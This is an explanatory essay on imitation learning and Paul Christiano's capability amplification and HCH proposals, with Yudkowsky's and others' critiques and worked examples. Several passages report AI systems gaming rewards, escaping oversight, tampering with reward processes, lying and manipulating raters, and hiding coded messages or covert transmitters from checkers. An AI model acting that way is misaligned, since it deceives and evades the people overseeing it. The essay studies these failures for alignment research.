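# Capability amplification and the imitation of humans as routes to AI alignment, and the objections to them

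## Why copy a person, and what a copy cannot do

Paul Christiano defines AI alignment as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what the people responsible for them want. The definition concerns a system's aims, not its success. An assistant is still aligned if it buys apples because it wrongly believes its owner wants them. A system that understands its owner perfectly but works towards some other end is not aligned, however competent it is.

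In some alignment proposals, developers would build a machine that does what a trustworthy person would do. Because one person's abilities are limited, they would then set many copies of the machine to work together. The best-known version of this idea is capability amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, who leads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and helped invent the training technique that made ChatGPT possible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote the best-known critique of it in 2018.

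### Copying an answer and searching for one

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every input. The term covers people as well as machines. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) treats both the imitator and the person it copies as policies that choose actions based on what has happened so far. The definition leaves out motives and thoughts, so two policies are the same if they give each action the same probability for every input.

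In imitation learning, developers train a system to predict what a person would do and then to do it. In reinforcement learning, they train a system to act so that it receives a high reward, a number that a program or a person assigns.

Suppose a company wants a machine to answer letters of complaint. It could collect ten thousand replies by its best clerk and train a system to write the reply that the clerk would write. Or it could let a system generate its own replies, have the clerk mark each one out of ten, and reinforce whatever earns high marks. With a weak system, the two methods may produce much the same letters. With a strong one, they produce different letters, because the clerk would give high marks to some replies that he or she would never write. For example, a reply that falsely reports the customer as satisfied might get a ten. Training on marks would then reinforce that reply,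 while imitation would not teach the system to write it, because the clerk's files contain nothing like it.

Failures of this kind are familiar on a small scale. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, list several: a simulated humanoid that was rewarded for walking but moved in bizarre ways instead, policies that scored well by exploiting errors in a simulator, and systems that maximised clicks on social media and changed their users in ways nobody had intended. They expect worse from a sufficiently capable system, which would probably recognise that it could secure its reward by escaping oversight and interfering with the process that sets the reward. Christiano takes a similar view of more recent systems. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), a set of public lectures, he argued that present training methods produce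 models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that penalties for cheating sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly.

Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, pointed out that much of machine learning was already imitation. Object recognition systems copied the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and transcription systems copied typists. Reinforcement learning was the most prominent exception, but even there researchers had become interested in imitation, because outside simple domains it was hard to define a reward that led to the desired behaviour. The large language models that followed use both methods. As Cohen and colleagues describe them, developers first train a purely predictive model, then apply reinforcement learning to it with a penalty for straying too far from the original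 predictions. The quality of the imitation therefore already affects how such systems behave.

### The argument for an exact copy

An exact imitation of a person is a copy whose outputs have the same probabilities as the person's in every situation. If the person would ask nine times in ten before sending a risky message, and would never sabotage a power station, the same is true of the copy. The copy is therefore as trustworthy as the person, and we can conclude this without defining good conduct or understanding what goes on inside the machine.

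Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, singled this out as the idea that interested him most in the proposal he was criticising. He wrote that an exact imitation has "exactly the same alignment properties as the human", which is not true of a reinforcement learner that maximises the human's approval. He gave the example of a system that writes programs to solve a Rubik's Cube. A developer can run each program, check that it solves cubes, count the moves, and reward the system for programs that do well. But a program could pass every check and earn the reward while also switching the computer's memory on and off to send out mobile phone signals. An exact copy of an honest programmer writes only what that programmer would have written, so it is no more likely than the programmer to include a hidden transmitter.

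Christiano had put the attraction more simply in the essay *Against mimicry*, on the website Arbital. He called such a machine a copycat, and its main advantage was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't hatch a plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. (As the title suggests, he ended up rejecting the plan, because real machines cannot copy people exactly.)

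The argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) does not require the person being copied to be especially good. Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A machine that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, whereas an advanced imitator probably imitates well. This is a good argument against that particular catastrophe, but it is weaker as a general guarantee because the historical record covers only people with ordinary human opportunities. Nobody has yet been able to think at a thousand times normal speed alongside a million duplicates.

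Yudkowsky set a higher standard and thought that some people met it. He named Christiano and the researcher Carl Shulman as people he would more or less give the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back.

The argument also assumes that the person would stay trustworthy in the copy's situation, which may be very unlike the person's own. Christiano's essay defines that situation by imagining the user operating the machine by remote control, with outputs in exactly the format that the machine uses. Because the user will know things that the machine's sensors miss, the machine has to predict what the user would do given only the sensor readings. This definition leaves open whether the user would behave well. A person who behaves decently during a day at the controls of a robot might not do so when running for years on end, or when passing notes among thousands of duplicates, none of whom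 can see the whole task. Yudkowsky counted "still being a good person under some odd strains" among the things that a copy would have to preserve. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the more basic worry that humans themselves may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case an exact copy would not be safe either.

Developers also cannot record how a person behaves as one of a million copies, since that has never happened. In the strangest situations, the machine therefore has to extrapolate from recordings of ordinary behavior, such as a person working at a desk.

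### Measuring the gap

Real imitations are not exact, and to discuss how inexact they are one needs a measure. Fidelity means how close an imitation comes to the person on some stated measure, and the usual choice is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler). It measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical. For a person P and an imitator Q that choose among actions a, it is

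KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) · log₂( P(a) / Q(a) )

For each action, one takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and weights it by how often the person chooses that action. The sum over all actions is in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

Suppose the person asks for confirmation before sending a message 90% of the time and sends it at once the other 10%, while the imitator's split is 80% and 20%.

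| Action | Person | Imitator | log₂ of the ratio | Weighted by the person's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.153 |
| Send at once | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.000 | −0.100 |
| Total | | | | 0.053 bits |

An observer who watches the person at work, without knowing whether the person or the imitator is acting, gets 0.053 bits of evidence from each choice on average. One bit is enough to double the odds in favour of the right answer, so the observer needs about nineteen choices to double them, which makes this a fairly good imitation.

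In a second example, the person never wipes the company's database, and the imitator wipes it once in a thousand decisions. The person leaves the database alone with probability 1 and the imitator with probability 0.999, so the divergence is log₂(1/0.999), or about 0.0014 bits. By this measure, the second imitator is about 37 times closer to the person it copies than the first. But it will wipe the database about a thousand times in a million decisions, and software that runs in thousands of copies could easily make that many.

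A small divergence between the imitator and the person gives some protection. If the divergence is d bits, the imitator can give a total probability of at most 1 − 2⁻ᵈ to all the things that the person never does. The divergence therefore has to shrink along with the acceptable risk. To keep a forbidden action below one in a billion with this bound, a developer would need a divergence of about 1.4 billionths of a bit. A tester who simply watched the machine would wait a billion decisions, on average, to see a failure that rare.

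The divergence also depends on the order of the two names. If they are swapped, so that the observer is watching the imitator, the first example changes only a little, from 0.053 to 0.064 bits. In the database example the divergence becomes infinite, because a single wiped database proves that the person was not at the keyboard. A safety engineer would like to control this reversed divergence, but ordinary training by prediction controls the original one. It scores the imitator on actions that the person took, so any probability the imitator gives to an action the person never took affects the score only by slightly reducing the probability of the other actions. Cohen and colleagues use almost the same example in a short proof, and remark that a small divergence from the trusted person to the imitator is typically all that such training can be expected to deliver.

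Averaging over situations hides errors as much as averaging over actions does. If an emergency makes up one decision in ten thousand, an imitator could be off by ten bits in the emergency, an enormous error, and raise its average error by only a thousandth of a bit. Cohen and colleagues also note that in general one mistake during learning can lead to completely different events, and the imitator may then face circumstances in which nobody ever watched the person act.

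### The ceiling

Even a perfect copy has a drawback, which is that it is only as clever as the original.

A software copy of a person can run as fast as the hardware allows, and making more copies takes only more hardware. A copy that thinks a hundred times as fast as the original does a hundred days' work in a day, and ten thousand copies can read ten thousand contracts at once. But each copy would still miss any clause that the original would have missed.

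*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which proposed learning a reward from human feedback instead, objected to imitation mainly because even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Where imitation has led to superhuman results, the gain has typically come from carrying out human sequences of actions faster, more reliably and more consistently. Even this modest gain makes the imitation less exact, since it leaves out the person's lapses. The paper concluded that imitation was unlikely to compete with other methods in the long run, though imitators might serve as research assistants who help with other work on alignment. That conclusion favoured the paper's own proposal, but *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which is much more favourable to copying humans, also found no reason to expect a model trained purely to imitate people to generalise beyond their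 ability. It suggested having a model predict the work of people it had never seen, such as more capable people who might exist under some stated condition. That would raise the limit only to the best that any conceivable human could do.

A copy may also be less capable than the person it copies. People keep learning for decades, and a system that reproduces how someone behaves over an afternoon does not necessarily reproduce how that person would master a new science over ten years.

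Human-level reasoning might be enough if nobody built anything stronger. But a machine that searches for high reward is not limited to human-level reasoning, and less careful rivals may overtake developers who only copy careful people. This is the reason for amplifying the copy, which means using it many times over, with more time and computation, so that the whole acts as a more capable policy than the copy alone.

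Christiano thought this could be done without losing what made the person trustworthy. Yudkowsky doubted it, and doubted even more that anyone could make a close enough copy without first building something more dangerous. They disagree about how good the copy must be, and about whether many copies working together can achieve what one cannot. Most of the later work concerns one of these two questions.

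## 2014 to 2016: Christiano's early proposals for imitation and his doubts about it

Between 2014 and 2016, before he defined capability amplification, Christiano wrote a series of essays about machines that would be useful without pursuing goals of their own. Some would take whatever action their user would rate highest, while others would do what the user would do. He found faults in both designs.

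### Choosing the action that the overseer would rate highest

*Approval directed agents*, on Arbital, describes a machine called Arthur and its overseer, Hugh, the person who judges its behaviour. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Because Arthur works from predicted ratings, Hugh seldom has to rate anything himself and can oversee many such machines at once.

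This sounds like training on marks, but a machine trained that way can gain by manipulating the marker, whereas an approval-directed machine goes by what Hugh would think of the plan now. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), a sympathetic reassessment of the idea, credits the researcher Abram Demski with a neat way of putting this: a brainwashed overseer might be delighted with the plan to brainwash him, but the overseer as he is today would reject it. (IDA is a training method that Christiano proposed later.)

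The quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever is less capable, Arthur or Hugh. If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when Hugh is wrong. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving the imaginary Hugh hours to spend on each decision, along with assistants and powerful computers. Hugh could also judge much smaller steps, such as which line of play to examine next. Christiano argued that if every one of a machine's billions of small decisions had that much thought behind it, the machine as a whole could be much smarter than Hugh.

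Arthur's choices depend heavily on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur must decide whether to cross a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to anything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano proposed that Hugh give a very bad rating to a wrong crossing and only a small penalty for needless caution. If a needless detour gets 0.995, for example, the detour's expected rating is slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur takes it.

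Christiano expected mistakes in such a system to be fairly harmless. An apathetic Hugh who rated actions carelessly would get a half-hearted machine, whereas a machine with the wrong goal would work against its user and hide the problem. But he was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed machine without goal-directed processes inside it, and he thought this was probably the most important open question. The 2026 reassessment adds two difficulties. No human can inspect billions of plans, so the machine needs a learned stand-in for Hugh, which may judge plans differently than he would. And if the machine is inventing a new technology, even a faithful stand-in will understand its plans no better than Hugh would.

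### How much error the two designs can stand

Christiano thought the choice between approval and imitation depended on how capable the machine was. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he recommended approval for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the person rating them, and imitation for very powerful ones, which can copy a person. But real systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and subhuman in others, so one might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

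In another Arbital essay, Christiano grouped both designs under the name "act-based agents", together with machines that take the actions their user would prefer them to take. He argued that all of them could tolerate a lot of error. Even someone with the vaguest understanding of people can guess that a user would not kill himself, approve of being killed or want to be killed. A machine with a roughly correct understanding of its user would therefore ask what to do and avoid manipulation, and its understanding would improve from there. He compared the behaviours that are good enough to a massive crater around the right one, and a developer would only have to land somewhere inside it.

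If that is right, fidelity matters much less than one might fear. Yudkowsky objected that a machine might learn to predict people by assuming that they maximise some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because killing them would maximise it. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human being, so the dispute was about how hard it is for a machine to notice that such a prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, thought the crater argument plausible for actions drawn from something like the human distribution, but he expected trouble from a machine that optimised. His distinction favours imitation over approval, because an approval-directed machine looks for the action with the highest predicted rating, and that prediction may be badly wrong.

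### The robot that learns to fail

Christiano's Arbital essay *Against mimicry* starts by answering some easier objections to imitation. For example, if a person is bad at controlling a robot by hand, one AI system can handle the basic motions while the person strings them together, and a second system can learn from the result. He cannot answer a harder objection, that most real machines cannot copy a person exactly in any rich domain. Even a machine that is superhuman in many ways may fail to match some human performance, so a developer has to decide what counts as the best inexact copy.

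In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them almost exactly as the person does. Christiano pointed out that, by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The figures below follow from his example if the robot's failures look identical to the person's.

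| Measure | Robot always fails | Robot always stacks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the person in one trial | 5% | 0% |
| How often an observer can tell which of the two is acting | 97.5% | 100% |
| KL divergence from robot to person | 4.3 bits | infinite |
| KL divergence from person to robot | infinite | infinite |

The person wants the robot to stack slowly, but slow stacking scores worse or no better on every line because the person never does it.

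Christiano concluded that an imitator is not guaranteed to avoid doing "anything I wouldn't do", and that nobody should want such a guarantee, since a useful robot would violate it. The robot cannot match the person's behaviour exactly, so what it does will depend on how it approximates that behaviour. The obvious response is to return to maximisation. The developer could infer a goal from the person's behaviour and have the robot pursue it, or have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour and train the robot to score highly. Christiano called this sensible, and the only response that anyone understood at the time. But it again produces a machine that searches for high scores, with the dangers that imitation was supposed to remove, so he still thought it was worth spending some time trying to fix direct imitation.

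Michael Cohen, lead author of *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, later answered this essay in the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*. He did not see why imitation needed more than good sequence prediction. He argued that a machine that approximates the best possible prediction of the person's next action has a clear target, because it is minimising the divergence from the person to the imitator. It might fail as the robot does if it had too little data or a bad approximation, but in time it would learn as much of what the person can do as it is able to learn. He thought that wishing the machine would just get the task done amounted to wishing for a safe general AI.

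The table partly supports Cohen, since the robot's preference for failure comes from the reversed divergence and the other two measures. But minimising Cohen's divergence does not restore the guarantee. Suppose the person solves 95% of Sudoku puzzles and returns the rest blank, while the imitator can only narrow each solution down to a thousand equally likely grids. To minimise Cohen's divergence, the imitator should return a blank 5% of the time and otherwise pick one of the thousand grids at random. This is better than always giving up, and the thousand will shrink as the imitator improves. Until then, about 95% of its answers will be wrong grids, which the person never produces.

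### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a different fix, in which the person makes himself easier to copy. Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing a clear explanation, and Eva, a second AI system, guesses who produced each result. Eva scores 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur's score is the opposite. Arthur knows nothing about the purpose of the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh also tries to pass for Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

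The game extends generative adversarial training, in which one network produces imitations of some data and another learns to spot them. The data are ordinarily fixed, but here Hugh, who is their source, cooperates with Arthur, the imitator. In the blocks example, Eva would soon recognise Hugh by his speed, so he would slow down to ten seconds. Hugh never drops the blocks in this game, so Arthur would reveal himself by dropping them and would do best to stack them slowly too. Neither machine is trying to achieve anything outside the game. If Eva can recognise a catastrophe, Arthur also has good reason to avoid causing one, because Hugh would almost certainly not have caused it.

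Arthur can learn whatever lies in what Christiano called the intersection of its abilities and Hugh's. This intersection can be very small. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it contains no way of moving at all. The method fails on a task when Eva can learn to sort the ways of doing it into two sets, one containing nothing Arthur can learn to do and the other nothing Hugh can learn to do. The argument assumes that Eva can tell success from failure. Hugh must also understand Eva's model well enough to know how it distinguishes him from Arthur, which might require explanations from Eva or a lot of trial and error.

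Once trained, Arthur would act alone most of the time. Occasionally the system would pause before taking an action. Hugh, without seeing Arthur's choice, would choose an action of his own that might pass for Arthur's, and Eva would try to tell the two actions apart. Arthur would choose every action as if one of these checks were about to happen.

In a companion essay, Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano showed how close this was to a method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had published in 2004. In their method, the equivalent of Eva learns a rule that separates the expert from every strategy the machine has tried so far, and the machine then looks for a new strategy that the rule classes as the expert's. If Eva considered only the latest strategy, the two could keep repeating the same cycle of rules and strategies. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the machine could do as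 well as the expert on any such rule. Christiano gave the example of a video game where it can't. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do, so Eva's rule becomes "if it collects a star, it's a human". The machine then keeps trying for stars it will never get and scores few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. Under Christiano's scheme, the human looks at the rule, stops collecting stars and lets Eva learn a new rule. He admitted that the human's task would usually be much harder. A player whose natural path through the game looks distinctively human might have to steer an AI-controlled character with simple instructions such as "move to point X".

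Cohen thought that meeting halfway gave the worst of both worlds, or at least did no better than imitation. This follows from his view that more data and better approximation will fix the machine's shortcomings in the blocks problem, in which case Hugh gains nothing by handicapping himself. But if the robot's arm will never get any faster, Hugh's slow demonstration teaches it something that recordings of his normal stacking would not.

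### Three related problems

Even with a cooperative Hugh, an imitator will meet situations that the demonstrations did not cover, where one wrong prediction could be catastrophic. Jessica Taylor's Arbital page *Reliable prediction* (2016, posted as jessicat) considers predictors that can recognise when they may be wrong. One approach is KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which the machine keeps, say, a hundred candidate models of the person, at least one of which is good. If all the candidates that have done well so far nearly agree about a new question, the machine answers it. Otherwise it asks the person and scores the candidates against the reply. Researchers can show that this works for a small set of candidates or for simple linear models, but hardly for anything more complicated. Cohen regarded the problem as one of calibrating confidence and did not think it threatened imitation.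 Researchers are still working on it. *Learning When to Stop*, by Goel, Pei and Wang, studies imitators that may stop when the environment has changed and they can't act reliably.

Developers also have to choose how to score complex outputs such as text or pictures. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two methods. One uses an adversary like Eva, who can check whether a Sudoku solution is right and so catch an imitator that can't do Sudoku. But the adversary may be unable to find a coded message that the imitator hides in a picture of a cat. The other method has the imitator state a probability distribution and scores it on the probability it gave to the person's real answer. This removes the incentive to hide messages, but makes it hard to tell whether the imitator is any good in absolute terms. It may also be impractical, because a machine that can efficiently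 produce humanlike answers can't necessarily show efficiently how probable each answer was. Cohen replied that ordinary supervised learning would suffice if it came close enough to ideal reasoning, though he conceded that this was a non-answer.

The third problem is that a full imitation wastes effort reproducing many habits that nobody needs. In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, jessicat (2016) proposed scoring the imitator more heavily on the features that matter. For instance, if the person's answers are numbers, the imitator could match their average and spread and ignore the rest of the distribution. A more ambitious version infers a reward function from the person's actions and then runs a somewhat random reinforcement learner on it. She was unsure how safe any of this would be, because a machine that does part of a task differently from a human may do that part dangerously.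 Cohen found the ideas interesting and said they dealt with a problem he had been setting aside.

### A problem of performance

Christiano's doubts at this stage were mostly about whether imitation would work well enough. Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* says that most approaches to controlling AI have trouble keeping a system's behaviour as intended while its abilities grow, whereas apprenticeship learning has trouble keeping its performance optimal. In February 2016, Christiano wrote that imitation might stop working, and that developers would then replace or supplement it. He thought the main reason was that copying how someone does a task is often harder than doing the task some other way, but he did not expect this difficulty to become radically worse as machines improved.

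Christiano also thought that imitation could go beyond human level. The person giving the demonstration could use AI systems, and a machine that copied the person and the systems together might do far more than the person could alone. Yudkowsky (2016) defined such machines in *Imitation-based agent* that June and credited Christiano with inventing them as the starting point for larger proposals, in which each new AI would imitate a human working with earlier ones.

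## 2016: Capability amplification defined

Christiano's earlier designs took a person's behaviour or judgement as the standard for a machine to meet. In October 2016 he published a different idea in *Capability amplification*, which he reposted on LessWrong in 2019. It starts from the difficulty of saying what a powerful machine should do. Developers hope the machine will act and judge better than people do, so they don't want it merely to imitate people or to take whatever actions look good to them. A simple goal such as "pick the winning move" leaves out almost everything developers care about, and stating the rest precisely would be a massive project. Many of the consequences that matter also take years or decades to arrive, which makes them nearly useless as a training signal.

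Christiano proposed defining what makes one policy better than another instead of what makes a policy good. He wanted a transformation, which he called capability amplification, that would turn any policy A into a better policy A⁺, typically by applying A many times and using far more computation. He considered this the most plausible way to define the goals of powerful AI systems. The main alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from what they do, but he thought it still faced hard philosophical problems and would probably need something like amplification too.

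### Salt and sugar

In Christiano's example, someone asks a question-answering system, A, whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and A can't answer. A person then gets twenty seconds to answer the question with A's help (for real tasks he had something more like eight hours in mind). The person asks A how to quantify solubility, and A answers that one measures how much of the substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, and A gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person divides the second figure by the first, gets about 5.6, and answers that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

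A⁺'s answer is whatever the person has come up with when the time runs out. A already had both figures, so the person only had to choose the questions and divide. But A⁺ still depends on A for the facts. If A had given 36 grams for salt, the person would have had little chance of noticing the error in twenty seconds and would have reported a ratio of about 56.

### Reachability and obstructions

In the general version, A⁺ is a process that receives a series of observations and responds to each with an action. The process can start any number of agents that follow policy A, copy them and interact with them. People can take part too, and can work from scratch if that is easier than using A. Christiano set the time limit at one day and assumed that A takes one second per episode, so the process could run A 86,400 times even if it ran only one copy at a time. A⁺ is much slower than A and uses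 more resources, but the only requirement is that it be better than A.

"Better" refers to a preference order. Christiano wrote A ⪰ B to mean that we would be at least as happy with policy A as with policy B in every situation that could realistically come up. The order covers conduct as well as skill, because nobody would be happier with a policy that answered harder questions but sometimes betrayed its users. An amplification method that made a policy more capable by making it less trustworthy would fail by definition.

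Christiano then took a class of policies, 𝒜, that a machine can run efficiently, such as everything that a ten-layer neural network can do. A policy C is reachable from A if either of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C, so that one round of amplification does at least as well as C.
- Some intermediate policy B in 𝒜 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

The natural starting point is the trivial policy ∅, which never does anything. ∅⁺ is whatever a person can do from scratch in a day. If some fast policy B does no better than that, B is reachable from ∅. B⁺ is a day's work by someone who can call on thousands of episodes of B, and it may match a policy C that no person could match alone. The intermediate policies have to be fast because a process that takes a day can't serve as a one-second component of the next one. Christiano planned to train a new model at each stage. Ideally, every policy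 in 𝒜 would be reachable from ∅.

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower part 𝓛 and an upper part 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as even one policy in 𝓗. Some policies are unreachable from ∅ exactly when there is an obstruction with ∅ in 𝓛. If some policies are unreachable, then ∅ and everything reachable from it form 𝓛, and the rest form 𝓗. No policy in 𝓛 can be amplified into one at least as good as a policy in 𝓗, because that policy in 𝓗 would then be reachable and belong in 𝓛. Conversely, if an obstruction has ∅ in 𝓛, every chain of amplifications that starts from ∅ stays in 𝓛. Christiano hoped that research would produce both a method that reaches many policies and an obstruction proving that the method can reach no more.

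Readers found several problems with these definitions. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noticed that Christiano had also described reachability as a chain in which each policy is "no better than" the amplification of the one before. If some policies are incomparable, this is a weaker condition than A⁺ ⪰ B. For example, if B is worse than A⁺ at chemistry but better at law, then B is not better than A⁺, but A⁺ ⪰ B is still false. Shah suggested requiring that each amplification be at least as good as the next policy in the chain.

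Chris Leong raised a more practical objection: a worse policy may amplify better than a better one. For example, a policy that gives rough answers but shows its working could be more useful to a team than one that gives polished answers with no explanation. The best route to a better policy might therefore go through one that looks worse, and Leong saw no tractable way to choose it. Another commenter, Hoagy, added that there are exponentially many candidates, so a policy can count as reachable even though nobody has a way to find the route to it.

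Hoagy also suggested comparing policies by their average performance over the situations we expect, which would make it easier to call one policy better than another. He acknowledged that this was a much weaker comparison. An average can hide a disastrous response to a rare emergency, and the same problem arises when an average is used to measure how faithful an imitation is.

### A function stored in a brain

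To construct an obstruction he could prove, Christiano imagined that his brain stored a random function f, which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of zeros and ones, as if by a separate coin toss for each string. The only way to learn its value on a string is to read him the string, one bit per second, and then ask.

Suppose the time limit is three seconds, ignoring the moment he needs to reply. Amplification can in principle recover f for all fourteen strings of one to three bits, but not for the sixteen strings of four bits, because none of them can be read to him in time. Reading the first two bits to one copy of him and the last two to another doesn't help, since neither copy hears the whole string. The values for shorter strings don't help either, because every value came from a separate toss. A policy that guessed would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting all sixteen right.

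More rounds of amplification make no difference. Let N be the time limit in seconds, and let 𝓛 be the set of policies that need f only on strings of up to N bits. A table of f for those strings is enough to simulate any policy in 𝓛. It is also enough to simulate Christiano's part in the amplification, since he never hears more than N bits. The amplified policy combines the two, so it too needs only the table and remains in 𝓛. Most interesting classes of policies include some outside 𝓛. For example, some neural network happens to have the right value of f for a longer string in its weights, but no amount of amplification would let anyone identify that network.

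Whether this matters depends on what f encodes. If f is just random bits, any other random bits would work as well. If it encodes Christiano's values, the amplified system may never learn things about him that take more than a day to find out. He thought this tolerable because, as with his act-based agents, a rough understanding of people would be enough at first. The system would know to avoid anything terrible, leave people in control and keep up with competitors, and it could learn the rest later. Commenting on the 2019 repost, Дмитрий Зеленский argued that a poor understanding of "terrible" could be catastrophic by itself, because computers think so fast that formal human control might not count for much.

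In the worst case, f encodes how to do things well, such as making accurate predictions. A policy with access to f could then outcompete every policy that amplification can produce.

### From a hint to a computer made of people

Christiano described four amplification schemes, each of which extends the one before.

The simplest is preprocessing. For each observation, the system starts a fresh agent that follows policy A and asks it to think of a useful hint for a copy of itself. It then passes the observation and the hint to a second agent, the leader, which chooses the action. Together the two agents have twice as long to think, and it shouldn't be hard to come up with a hint that is better than no hint.

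In the second scheme, the leader can create any number of agents, copy them and ask them questions before it acts. Preprocessing is the special case in which the leader creates one agent and asks that agent for a hint.

The third scheme is recursive, because every agent can create further agents. Ought, a research organisation that was trying to put these ideas into practice, reviewed them in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. The review illustrates recursion with the product 351 × 5,019. A worker can ask for 300 × 5,019 and similar pieces, leave each to a separate worker, and add up the results. Messages can also contain pointers, which refer to an agent or a piece of data without including its contents. Ought pointed out that without pointers the scheme could not even sort a list of a million items, because the list would not fit into a message that the first worker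 could read. With pointers, a worker can pass along "the rest of the list" without reading it.

Finally, universal amplification adds a large external memory. The system writes each observation into the memory and gives the leader its location. Agents can run programs on the memory, and the leader can have the system carry out whatever action a program returns. Christiano later favoured a formal version called meta-execution, in which a tree of agents works out even the steps that a single agent would otherwise take.

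"Universal" here means able to run any program. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one step at a time. Ought observed that workers can together run any program if each carries out one of these steps and passes on a pointer to the tape. Each worker needs to see only the current symbol and the rule for what to do with it.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, later compared versions with and without pointers in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumed a person who can solve any problem whose difficulty grows only moderately with its size (the class P, for polynomial time), and models that have learned their task perfectly. Plain imitation of such a person solves nothing outside P. Recursion with pointers can solve every problem that some program is guaranteed to settle eventually. Hubinger improved his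 first result for recursion without pointers in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), showing that it can solve every problem that a computer can settle in exponentially many steps. Each worker answers a small question, such as what state the computer is in after step i, by asking about step i − 1 and applying one rule. Even if the computation has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, the number of a step has at most 302 digits, so a worker can write it down.

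These results concern ideal workers in trees that nobody could build. In the discussion under Hubinger's first post, one reader argued that if physical machines can't solve problems outside P, no real machine will behave like the perfect models in his proofs, so safety arguments that assume such models won't apply to real machines. Another thought the ideal case was still useful to understand, but considered P a poor description of what people can do. A person can solve small instances of problems that become intractable as they grow, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that task is in P.

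### HCH and its cost

Let H be the behaviour of a person with all the available tools except A. An amplification method is a simple procedure that uses H and A. Since ∅ contributes nothing, ∅⁺ uses only H. A second round uses H and ∅⁺, but replacing each call to ∅⁺ with the procedure that defines it leaves only H. The same holds for every later round. Christiano argued that, under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a fixed point, Ω, which another round of amplification would not change. Nobody could compute Ω, but it is easy to describe as the result of letting people like H consult each other without end. Any policy that the method reaches can do only what Ω can do.

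Ω is very similar to a process that Christiano had described in January 2016 in *Humans Consulting HCH*. In that process, Hugh has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. Christiano thought HCH was, for the time being, the best way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though it had plenty of problems.

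Richard Kennaway asked how the recursion ever ends. If Hugh passes every question to the machine, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. Another reader, Vaniver, replied that Hugh can answer the questions he is able to and split the rest into smaller ones. To prove a conjecture, for example, Hugh might ask for three lemmas that would settle it. The copy working on the first lemma might ask for three simpler ones, and so on until a copy reaches a statement that he can prove directly. Copies in different branches of this tree may together prove the same lemma thousands of times.

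The commenter cousin_it worried that HCH might have more than one fixed point, and that one of them could be an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano agreed that if chains of questions never reach a bottom, a description of Hugh doesn't determine what HCH would say. He thought ruling out the bad solutions would take work, and he wouldn't count on a method finding the right one without it. Amplification from ∅ gives every finite stage a bottom, but a sufficiently persuasive wrong answer could still spread upwards from any level.

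Finite trees are also expensive. Suppose each person works for one day and asks ten questions, each of which goes to a new person. With d levels below the top, the number of person-days is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10ᵈ = (10ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / 9

| Levels below the top | Person-days | Years of one person's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1,111 | 3 |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | 3,042 |
| 9 | 1,111,111,111 | about 3 million |

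With six levels, answering a single question takes three thousand years of work. If everyone asks all ten questions at once, the copies work in parallel and the answer can arrive after about seven days, but if they wait for each reply before asking the next question, it takes the full three thousand years. Each further level multiplies the total work by about ten.

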